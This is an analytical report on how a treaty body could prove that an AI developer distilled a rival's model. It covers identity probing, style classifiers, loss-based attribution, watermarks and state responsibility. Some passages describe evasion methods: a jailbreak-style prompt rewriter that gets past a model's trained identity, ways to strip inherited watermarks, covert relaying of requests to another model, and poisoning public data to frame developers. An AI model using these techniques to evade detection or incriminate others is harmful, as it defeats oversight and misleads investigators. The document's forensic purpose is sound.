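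Independent examiners should handle the logs, because the logs contain other people's secrets. Anthropic's September cases include live passwords for a Russian government database, internal code from Chinese companies, and the personal details of hundreds of Xiaomi's users. Anthropic also describes surveillance footage of one person, uploaded by someone it believes is affiliated with the Chinese military. China would not want American officials to study this material under the pretext of a treaty case, and the customers never agreed to let either government read it. The examiners should come from neither country, read the records at a secure site, remove personal details, and report only what bears on the alleged violation. China should be able to propose searches and question the examiners about their methods, but it should not receive a copy of the logs, which would also show a distiller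 how the provider caught it.

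## Testing the accused model

If the logs don't prove that the student model was trained on the teacher's outputs, testing the student may provide the missing evidence, because training leaves traces in a model's behaviour. A student may give the teacher's name as its own, imitate the teacher's style, or assign unusually high probabilities to sentences the teacher generated.

An undistilled model can show the same traces if online text from the supposed teacher contaminated its training data, or if the two models share an ancestor, meaning that both learned from the same third model or data set. A test helps the treaty body only if it distinguishes these cases from distillation.

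### Models that give another company's name

The simplest test is to ask the accused model who made it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, using a program that keeps rewriting its questions to get past what a developer has taught a model about its identity. They began with 50 prompts on topics such as the model's team, technology and location, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. Under their strict score, an answer counts only if the model claims to be a different known model, such as Claude or GPT.

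By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 gave a false identity in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and Alibaba's Qwen-Max also gave many suspicious answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, while Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

People who checked a sample of the strict judgments on DeepSeek-V3 agreed with GPT-4o mini about 96% of the time. This figure measures how accurately GPT-4o mini recognises a false name. The study could not measure how often it would be wrong to infer distillation from a false name, because that would require models known to be undistilled, which it did not have.

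The study's figures suggest that this second error rate could be high. A base model has learned to continue text, much of it from the web, but its developer has not yet taught it to behave as an assistant. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 29% of attempts, more often than DeepSeek-V3, while the fine-tuned version did so in 8%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B was 21% in the base version and zero after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. Contamination explains the figures at least as well, because a model trained on many transcripts in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT will tend to do the same. The figures also show that ordinary fine-tuning can remove the symptom, so a model that gives its own name correctly may still be distilled.

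*STEMMA* (2026) criticises the study for relying on a jailbreaking tool and uses manually designed, indirect prompts instead. Better prompts may get the model to give more false names, but they cannot show where it learned them. A positive result shows only that the training data contained text in which an assistant used the other name.

### Classifiers of style

In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text, announced a more sophisticated comparison. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), its researchers Bitton, Bitton and Nisan argue that models write in distinct and consistent styles even when a user asks for a different one. They trained three classifiers on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and named a source only when all three agreed. Digital Journal reports a precision of 99.88% and a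 false-positive rate of 0.04%.

Copyleaks advertised a "74.2% stylistic overlap" between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's model, meaning that the classifiers attributed about three-quarters of R1's texts to OpenAI. As statements of authorship, all of those attributions were wrong, because R1 had written the texts. The 0.04% measures how often the classifiers name the wrong author, but the treaty body would need to know how often an undistilled model happens to write like OpenAI's.

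*Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reports that its classifiers rated Microsoft's Phi-4, the comparison model, 99.3% independent. But *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Phi-4 as an example of a model built by distillation. If that is right, the classifiers missed a distilled model almost completely, and a finding of independence does not clear a developer.

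Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence on what can be inferred from a model's style. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained a classifier on 10,000 of each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They then added Phi-4 to the set, trained the classifier without one model at a time, and made it attribute that model's answers to one of the others. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, though OpenAI is not thought to have distilled Phi-4. A classifier that has to choose will always name one of the other models, whether or not distillation took place, and it cannot show which model was trained on the other's answers.

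In another experiment, they fine-tuned two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%, even though neither model had been trained on the other's output. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model on answers from different teachers, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Style therefore does pass from teacher to student, but two models can also share a style because both were trained on the same public data.

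More recent work suggests that these traces are hard to disguise. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found that fingerprints persisted after they suppressed obvious cues and paraphrased the texts, even in distilled models and in different adaptations of one base model. This makes a resemblance easier to detect but does not explain how it arose.

### Picking the teacher from a list

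A treaty accusation names a particular teacher, so the test should distinguish that teacher from others. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, distilled the small model GPT-2 from each of five open models and tried to identify the teacher from the student's texts. Similarity of wording barely separated the true teacher from the others, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing how predictable the student's text was to each candidate teacher did not help either. For example, summaries by the student of Google's Gemma were less predictable to Gemma than other students' summaries were.

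Grammar worked better. The researchers recorded common sequences of four parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition and noun, and trained a simple classifier on them. It identified the teacher correctly 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. (These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly different ones.) Even at its best, the classifier was wrong 29% of the time, although the true teacher was always among the five candidates. If the real source were a sixth model or a public data set, the method would still pick one of the five.

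Lee and colleagues took the other approach and had a model grade how closely each system's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.63. An earlier version of GPT-4o reached only 4.24. To check that the measure responds to distillation, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. A score could also be high because two developers prefer answers of the same length and layout, so a high score is a reason to investigate but does not identify a source.

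### Copied weights and learned outputs

Statistical tests on the model's internal probabilities are considerably stronger, but a tribunal could easily confuse the two kinds, tests for copied weights and tests for learned outputs. Tests for copied weights establish whether a developer took another company's model file. If it did and then modified the file, many of the numbers in the two files will still be close, and an examiner who has both can compare them. A student model that learned only from the teacher model's answers has its own weights, so the comparison will find no match. Some owners also hide a signal in their model's weights, but *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that this works only if the suspect model is one that the owner marked. The teacher's owner never trained the student, so it had no chance to mark it. The published accusations against Chinese developers mainly concern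 training on answers, so they require tests for learned outputs.

Rawat and colleagues developed one of the most thorough of these. They give the student a text written by a candidate teacher and measure its loss, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces. They do the same with a reference model R, usually an earlier version of the student S, and calculate

score = loss of R − loss of S

In an invented example, R has a loss of 1.10 on o1's answers and S has a loss of 0.80, so the score is the difference, 0.30. On Llama's answers the losses are 1.05 and 0.95, so the score is 0.10. Whatever happened between the two versions made S better at predicting o1's answers in particular. Comparing S's loss with R's matters because some teachers' texts are easy for any model to predict.

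In experiments with 19 student models the researchers distilled themselves, the method chose the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also chose correctly from ten candidates for seven models that others had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or its data. When the researchers had only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic conceal most of their models' reasoning from customers, so outsiders could not run the test properly on those models. The companies could supply the reasoning to a treaty body's examiners.

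Deciding whether distillation had happened was harder than choosing a teacher. The researchers counted a result as positive only if the leading candidate was ahead by a set threshold. When the data used to set the threshold included other students of the same teacher, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and, with the true teacher removed from the list, never identified another model as the teacher. When the data did not include that teacher, it did so in 5 of 19 cases. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was then only about 2.6 (13/19 divided by 5/19). An examiner who wants to test for distillation from Claude should therefore first distil several students from Claude, with Anthropic's permission, and calibrate the test on them.

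A positive result is also weak evidence of volume, because one student model showed its teacher's influence after training on just 32 answers. The accuser would therefore have to establish the minimum volume by other means.

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, using an older and much smaller DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The researchers also ran a test based on characters outside the basic ASCII set, which o1 and o3 use more often than other models do. It measures how much worse a model predicts o1's text when plain codes replace those characters. The loss increased by 0.06 to 0.07 in four students distilled from o1, and by 0.94 in R1. The large difference may partly reflect the choice of reference model, and the researchers describe the R1 results as preliminary.

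This is probably the best published behavioural evidence against DeepSeek, and China would have reasonable objections to it. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work. The controls came mostly from American companies, because the researchers thought legal constraints limited distillation between them. A Chinese expert might ask why anyone should assume that American companies follow each other's terms.

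A different kind of test checks whether particular questions were in the training set. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that a distilled model produces more tokens with near-certain probability when it answers questions from its training set. A provider could run this test with questions from its logs. But the accused developer may have trained on the same public mathematics problems using answers from its own model, so a positive result does not show which model produced the answers.

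### What a tiny p-value leaves open

Most of these papers report p-values, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if a specified "null hypothesis" is true. In the test of R1 with the unusual characters, the p-value was 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, less than one in a quadrillion. The null hypothesis was that replacing the characters makes no difference to R1's predictions. Rejecting it shows that there is some difference, but not that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs or that the chance of DeepSeek's innocence is one in a quadrillion.

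In the same experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B, a control that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With enough text, a test can detect a very slight relation, and almost any two language models are slightly related. Rawat and colleagues therefore argue that the size of the difference matters more here than its statistical significance.

Contamination, which DeepSeek itself has offered as an explanation, creates a real link between student and teacher, so testing more text makes the link more statistically significant. A shared ancestor has the same effect. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the highest-ranked teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. The researchers suggest that all three models may be in a line of influence from o1, and add that they had no suitable reference model for GPT-OSS. An examiner who relied on the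 ranking alone would conclude that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models.

The solution is to compare the accused model with models that had the same opportunity to pick up the teacher's text by accident. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, go part of the way. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a teacher's written reasoning, and another 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same kinds of question. They then scored a suspect by how closely it predicted the teacher's reasoning. Their p-value is a simple count:

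p = (1 + number of undistilled copies that score at least as high as the suspect) / (number of undistilled copies + 1)

With 50 undistilled copies for comparison, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, however closely the suspect resembles the teacher. This is less impressive than one in a quadrillion but much easier to interpret. Distilled and undistilled suspects overlapped heavily on individual questions, but when the researchers added up the evidence from 500 questions, the test identified every distilled suspect and cleared every undistilled one. It also flagged suspects that had learned from paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, though less clearly.

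The undistilled copies all came from the same base model and learned from clean answers. A real competitor's model might be contaminated, meaning that it was never distilled but its training data included millions of the teacher's answers from the web. Suppose a test flags 98% of distilled models, 2% of clean models and 40% of contaminated ones. If all undistilled models are clean, the likelihood ratio is 98/2 = 49, and a positive result raises the probability of distillation from 50% to 98%. If half of them are contaminated, the false-alarm rate is 21%, the ratio falls to 98/21 ≈ 4.7, and the same result raises the probability only to 82%. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for contaminated models.

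The right control is a model that learned from the same public data as the accused model, without any distillation. The treaty body could obtain one by taking the accused developer's own base model and repeating the fine-tuning without the disputed data. This control would retain whatever the base model had learned from the web. If the accuser alleges that the developer also trained the base model on the teacher's outputs, the examiners would need a different base model, trained on public pages from the same months. Training one is much more expensive and may be feasible only at a smaller scale.

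### Marked outputs

Providers can make distillation easier to detect by marking their outputs in advance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student model can inherit such a mark. In one common scheme, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on many such texts also begins to favour green tokens after the same pairs.

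A model that has never seen the marked text should choose green tokens 25% of the time. If examiners score 100,000 of its tokens, they expect 25,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 137. A count of 25,700 would raise the green share by just 0.7 percentage points, but it would be more than five standard deviations too high. A count that high happens by chance about once in six million trials.

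The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, only some of which were marked. How much marked text they needed depended on the examiner's access to the student model and on whether the provider had kept the exchanges.

| Access to the student | Provider has the exchanges used in training | Provider does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked gives p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked gives p below 10⁻⁵ |
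| Text answers only | 1% marked gives p below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% marked gives p below 10⁻⁵ |

Good logs make the behavioural test much stronger, but the test is easy to get wrong. If examiners prompt the student with marked text, it may repeat some of that text, and examiners who count the repeats can mistake them for inheritance. Before the researchers excluded such repeats, an innocent model queried through text alone produced average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. After the correction, the average was 0.42, about what would be expected by chance.

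Later studies have confirmed that marks can survive realistic distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three ways of marking a teacher's reasoning against an unmarked control. All three marks passed to the students, whose mathematics scores improved by 10 to 15% whether or not the reasoning was marked. *Asking Back* (2026) puts the mark in the teacher's conversational habits instead of its choice of words. Across 63 students, the habits transferred at 89% of the teacher's level in Gemma models and 81% in OLMo models, but only 45% in Qwen models, which are among the accused. A test that works on one family of models may therefore be much weaker on another.

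A teacher model can pass a mark to a student even when it gives only numerical scores. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student trained this way acquires a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems. This kind of distillation would be hard to detect with other tests because the student never sees the teacher's sentences. The paper cites an Anthropic article of August 2026, "How Claude's text watermark works", so some of Claude's text may already carry a mark suitable for detecting distillation.

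A determined developer can weaken or remove an inherited watermark. Sander and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning, on text written by people, weakened the evidence from a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, eliminated inherited marks, either by a targeted paraphrase of the training data or by neutralising the mark when the student model generates text. One of them worked at Zhipu AI (Z.AI), one of the accused companies. Publishing such research is proper, but the treaty body must assume that the accused companies know how to remove marks, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence of innocence.

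Planted facts may be harder to remove than statistical patterns. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, showed that models memorised plausible passages about an invented entity and its attributes when trained on them. Filters have difficulty finding such passages because they look like ordinary text. However, a provider that puts invented facts into its answers will sometimes mislead a legitimate customer. It would do better to vary an arbitrary detail, such as which of ten towns appears in a worked example, so that the answer stays correct.

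### Why examiners need the weights

An examiner who tests a model through the developer's public service may be testing a different model. According to Anthropic, customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model Kimi sometimes received answers relayed from Claude. If the examiner's questions also went to Claude, the answers would have Claude's style, its marks and perhaps its name. Every test would then be strongly positive for distillation, even if Moonshot had never trained Kimi on Claude's answers.

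Random spot checks might not reveal that a developer is relaying some requests to another company's model. DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for text that identified the programming tool in use, and relayed selected requests from tools such as Claude Code to Anthropic's Claude models. A test run through such a tool could then reach Claude while an ordinary question reached DeepSeek's model. Substitution can also help the accused, because a developer that recognises the examiners' accounts could answer them with a model that was not trained by distillation.

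If a developer has published the model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, examiners should download them and run the model on their own computers. They should also confirm that the published version is the one named in the accusation. For an unpublished model, the treaty body would have to order the developer to deliver a copy to a secure site, along with an earlier version for comparison. The developer should also deposit a hash of the weights when it releases the model.

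The examiners would still have to check that the file is the model customers use. They could send the same prompts to the copy and to the public service, from accounts that do not identify them, and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Sun and colleagues cite a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin for this. The examiners could also put a random string in each prompt and ask Anthropic to search its incoming requests for those strings. A match would prove that the service had relayed the prompt, but the search could miss a relayed prompt if an intermediary had rewritten it.

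### Who made the trace?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful as training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes one of several techniques for doing this. If a developer trains on the altered answers, the alterations may later appear in its model, where they would be excellent evidence of distillation.

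They would also be evidence made by the accuser. China could claim that an American provider had examined the student first and then written the altered text to include oddities the student already had, or that the provider had published the text on web pages where it knew a Chinese developer's software would collect it. China could also blame a third party. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a model can learn to write text that carries another model's watermark, and warns that an attacker could use this to damage the other model's reputation. Someone with enough marked text could similarly contaminate a public data set and incriminate every developer that used it.

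The provider can respond to the first of these charges by depositing a hash of its altered answers with a neutral body before sending them. To respond to the others, it should prepare two equally good versions of an arbitrary detail for each suspicious request and let a random number from the neutral body determine which one the customer receives. The provider keeps the other version secret and never uses it.

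Examiners later measure which version the student assigns the higher probability. If the student did not learn from those exchanges, this should be the version the provider sent about half the time. If it is the sent version in 560 of 1,000 pairs, the probability of getting that many or more by chance is about 1 in 12,000. General contamination and shared ancestors cannot explain the result, because they would affect both versions equally and the lottery took place afterwards.

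The remaining innocent explanation is that the exchanges leaked into public data. To test this, examiners should search the web and the main public data sets for the sent versions. Somebody may also have sold the transcripts, as vendors allegedly did to SenseTime. Training on purchased transcripts would still be unauthorised under the model clause, but the accuser's account of how the developer obtained them would be wrong.

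The lottery has practical weaknesses. Each pair gives a very faint signal, and a large student may retain almost nothing of a detail that appears once in its training data. A developer can paraphrase the answers, and the American agencies write that the accused companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Providers would probably need to mark many thousands of exchanges in several ways, and they should first test how much of the marking survives in students they distil themselves.

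### A protocol for the treaty body

An accuser should have to name the teacher, the student version and the period before anyone examines the student. Both parties' experts would then register with the treaty body the prompts, the amount of text, the scoring method and the result that will count as positive. Without registration, an accuser could run many tests and report only the best one. If an examiner tested each of DeepSeek's twelve alleged teachers independently at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%. Registered tests can include a correction for this.

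The provider would deposit its marks, keys and lottery records under seal from the day it first used them. The neutral body would release them to the examiners only after the developer had delivered its weights, so the developer could not use the keys to remove the marks.

The examiners should not know which model is accused. They would receive a set of models under code numbers, with names and other obvious signs of origin removed as far as possible. The table gives a reasonable selection of models.

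| Model in the set | What its result reveals |
|---|---|
| The accused student | Whether the test is positive |
| Students distilled from the named teacher | How often the test detects distillation |
| Students distilled from paraphrased answers | Whether the test survives an attempt at evasion |
| Models trained on the same public data without distillation | How often contamination causes a false alarm |
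| Students of a different teacher | Whether the test can tell teachers apart |
| Students of an earlier student of the named teacher | Whether the test mistakes indirect influence for direct distillation |

Two laboratories, one proposed by each side, could run the registered tests separately and hand in their scores before the treaty body reveals the code. If a test flags the contaminated controls about as often as the distilled ones, the body should disregard its result for the accused student.

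The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of 60 undistilled controls triggers a test, its true false-alarm rate is very likely below 5%, but 60 controls are too few to show that it is one in a million. With a detection rate of 95%, the likelihood ratio that the examiners can safely report is about 95/5 = 19. That ratio would raise even odds that the model was trained on the teacher's outputs to a probability of 95%. It would raise odds of 1 to 9 to a probability of about 68%, short of the 75% that would correspond to clear and convincing evidence. The lottery's strength does not depend on the number of controls, so it could justify a much higher ratio if the examiners trust the deposit and rule out a leak.

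Training sixty controls is feasible if fine-tuning is enough. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter student takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, so sixty would take about 1.1 × 10²³, around a ninth of the largest single run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would permit. However, most published tests used much smaller students, and their results may not carry over to a frontier model that learned from several teachers in several stages.

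The treaty body should also record negative results. If a test detects 95% of distilled controls and flags 2% of undistilled ones, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 5/98, or about 1 to 20, and would reduce a 50% probability of distillation to about 5%. An innocent developer would therefore benefit from submitting its weights. But these figures apply only if the distilled controls resemble the alleged case in how much of the teacher's text they were trained on and how hard their makers tried to hide the distillation.

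## Linking the conduct to a state and using intelligence

Logs and model tests can show that a company distilled a rival's model, but they are almost no evidence of what its government knew or ordered. Under the model clause, the United States would have to prove that China trained the student model itself or knowingly allowed the training in its territory. The proof would have to come from Chinese documents, exchanges between the two governments, or informants and intercepted messages that the United States would be reluctant to disclose.

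### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The rules for attributing conduct to a state come from articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law. They set out what an accuser has to prove, but not how convincing the proof must be.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, private conduct is not generally attributed to the state, so a company does not act for China merely because it is Chinese. The accuser must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State", in the words of a tribunal that the Commission quotes. The provider may be able to identify the actors from its logs. Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 describe the kinds of association that could matter in a distillation case.

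Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's conduct, whether the organ is a ministry, a town council or an army unit. This holds even if the organ disobeyed instructions. Some Chinese distillation apparently took place inside the armed forces. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 80 papers and patents, describes the work of Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so they could run it inside military networks.

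If a treaty had been in force, China could not have blamed a private company for that. The case might still have failed on other elements, because a model that summarises code for one unit may be too small to be a covered model. Two of the story's other examples, a drone-vision model and a target-recognition model, are weaker still, because AsiaOne does not name an American teacher model for either. A university used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media. Chinese law and practice would determine whether that university is a state organ.

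Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have governmental powers under the state's law. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct but whose ticket sales do not. If Chinese law gave an AI company the job of censoring online posts, the censorship might count as China's conduct, but training a commercial model would not.

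Most accusers of China would need to rely on Article 8, which treats a private company's conduct as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the 1980s the United States financed and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not in general for the contras' crimes. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes occurred. By the same reasoning, China could subsidise a developer's computing for years without becoming responsible for how the developer got its training data.

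The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the state used its ownership specifically to bring about the conduct. Z.AI, for example, has taken money from state-backed funds, but the United States would still need evidence that those investors had pushed it to distil.

In its 1999 *Tadić* appeal judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test that required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. The International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was trying an individual, not deding state responsibility, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for deciding state responsibility. Even if the test applied, it would hardly help the United States, because the published accusations do not allege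 that Chinese officials planned or supervised a campaign.

Article 11 applies when a state later adopts private conduct as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the students' seizure of the American embassy and decided to keep the hostages. Verbal approval is not enough, and China has not given even that. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. That argument defends the technique in general but does not adopt the alleged conduct.

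### Failing to prevent the conduct

A state can also be responsible for its own inaction. In the Commission's example, a government is not responsible for private individuals seizing an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building.

The International Court of Justice applied this distinction in the Bosnian case of 2007. Serbia had armed the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers, but the Court found no proof that Serbia had given instructions for the killings at Srebrenica or had effective control of the operation. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent them, because Serbian leaders must have known of the serious risk, had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state, and did not use it. Serbia was required to use the means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. The Court added that it was interpreting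 the Genocide Convention, not establishing a general duty of prevention. An AI treaty would therefore need to include its own duty of prevention.

The model clause's "knowingly allow" standard is narrower than a full due diligence duty, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches by private actors. Under a due diligence duty, the treaty body would consider what Beijing should have known and whether its precautions were reasonable, so a government that had never looked for such training could be in breach. Under the model clause, the government must have known of the training, or deliberately avoided finding out, and let it continue. Under either standard, there is no breach unless a developer did the training.

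China would have trouble arguing that it could not find out where a company's training data came from. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to explain the source of their training data if regulators ask, though this does not prove that any regulator asked. Negotiators could add a due diligence duty to the treaty to cover governments that prefer not to ask. The duty would also bind the United States, which may not want to audit American companies' training data on China's behalf.

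### What "likely" awareness would prove

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese AI sector turned to a strategy of distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", and they also use the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, reporting that political leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it. The treaty body should rely on the agencies' own words.

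Chinese officials' knowledge of the training would not satisfy Article 8, even if it were certain, because a ministry can know exactly what a company is doing without having ordered it. Under the model clause, that knowledge would be most of what the United States has to prove. It would otherwise need to show only that China could have stopped the training and did not. But the clause concerns a particular student model, so the officials must have known about that model's training. Officials who knew that Chinese developers in general learn from American models did not necessarily know that Moonshot AI was training Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs.

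ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. That range falls between "roughly even chance" and "very likely". The directive also distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgment is. An analyst may be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 70% estimate that depends on a single informant.

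This discipline is partly a response to the flawed estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, which the National Intelligence University notes contained unexplained confidence language. Congress then required reviews of how analysts express uncertainty, and since 2007 the directive has required analysts to give the basis for their confidence. The distillation advisory gives neither a confidence level nor a basis alongside either phrase. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but the agencies could have given the confidence level in a separate sentence.

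They may not have meant 55 to 80% at all. CISA is not an intelligence agency, and the directive does not apply to purely law enforcement information, which the FBI may have contributed. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used the official scale. Readers also interpret expressions of probability differently from the analysts who write them. In a survey published by the CIA, policy offices consistently assigned such expressions lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did.

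Even if the agencies did use the official scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%, that probability is too low for a public finding at the 75% threshold. Suppose the treaty body is 90% sure that a developer carried out the forbidden training, and takes "likely" as the probability that Beijing knew of it. The probability of the complete breach is then between 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 50% and 0.9 × 0.80 = 72%.

The treaty body should not simply adopt the agencies' figure either, because "likely" is a conclusion that includes the analysts' starting assumptions. If they began at even odds and ended at 80%, their evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4. If they began by assuming an 80% chance that Beijing knows what its largest AI companies are doing, and ended at 80%, they may have had no evidence specific to distillation.

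### What Chinese documents reveal

The most informative public evidence on the Chinese state's role is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

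Official encouragement is an act of the state. The International Law Commission notes that even informal "guidance" to private companies counts as state conduct under Article 4, although it may be lawful. Encouraging distillation in general would not breach the model clause, because a factory can use a small model that its supplier distilled, with permission, from a Chinese teacher model. The United States would need a document that recommends foreign teacher models, or one in which officials discuss a company's use of them.

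The papers in the review are better evidence of training than of state involvement. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described training smaller Qwen models on material that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had generated in languages other than Chinese. These admissions by the people who did the training are better evidence of use than inferences from logs or a model's style. But a data set of 10,750 examples might fall below the treaty's minimum volume, and a research model need not share any training data with the product of the same name. A collection of documents about distillation is also no basis for estimating how common the practice is.

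AsiaOne also reports that US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, complained that developers were collecting outputs from American models, and warned that some of this could be intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. From then on, Chinese regulators knew at least that the United States had complained. The treaty body would want the minutes, because the account comes from unnamed people and leaves open whether the Americans named any companies or dates.

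Some evidence counts against a general government instruction to distill rival models. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder banned his researchers from distilling competitors' models, apparently as early as 2023. One of China's largest technology companies would be unlikely to forbid something the government had ordered the industry to do. The government could still have instructed other companies to distill, or known that they were doing so and done nothing.

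The table compares the ways of holding China responsible with the public evidence for each.

| Basis of responsibility | What the accuser must prove about the state | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | A state organ did the training | A paper by a military unit that used GPT-3.5, probably for a small model |
| Article 5 | The company was exercising governmental powers when it trained the model | None |
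| Article 8 | The state instructed, directed or controlled the particular training | General encouragement of distillation |
| Article 11 | The state accepted the conduct as its own | The government denies the conduct |
| "Knowingly allow" | The state knew of the training and let it continue | "Likely" awareness, and the complaint made in Chengdu |
| Due diligence duty (not in the model clause) | The state did not take reasonable steps | Regulators can ask about training data, and made no firm commitment to act |

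### Five disputes over secret evidence

The United States has not published a message from a ministry to a company or an official's account of a meeting. Intelligence agencies collect this kind of evidence. If they have it, they will want to protect the informant or the intercept, a problem states have faced before.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The main source, an Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, had made up his story, and German intelligence had not let American analysts question him. Another was a defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. The number of sources means little until someone has traced each to its origin. Suppose two reports each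 have a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent, they raise even odds to 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. If both come from the same informant, the odds are only 5 to 1, or 83%. In a distillation case, the common origin could easily be a provider's briefing to the intelligence agencies.

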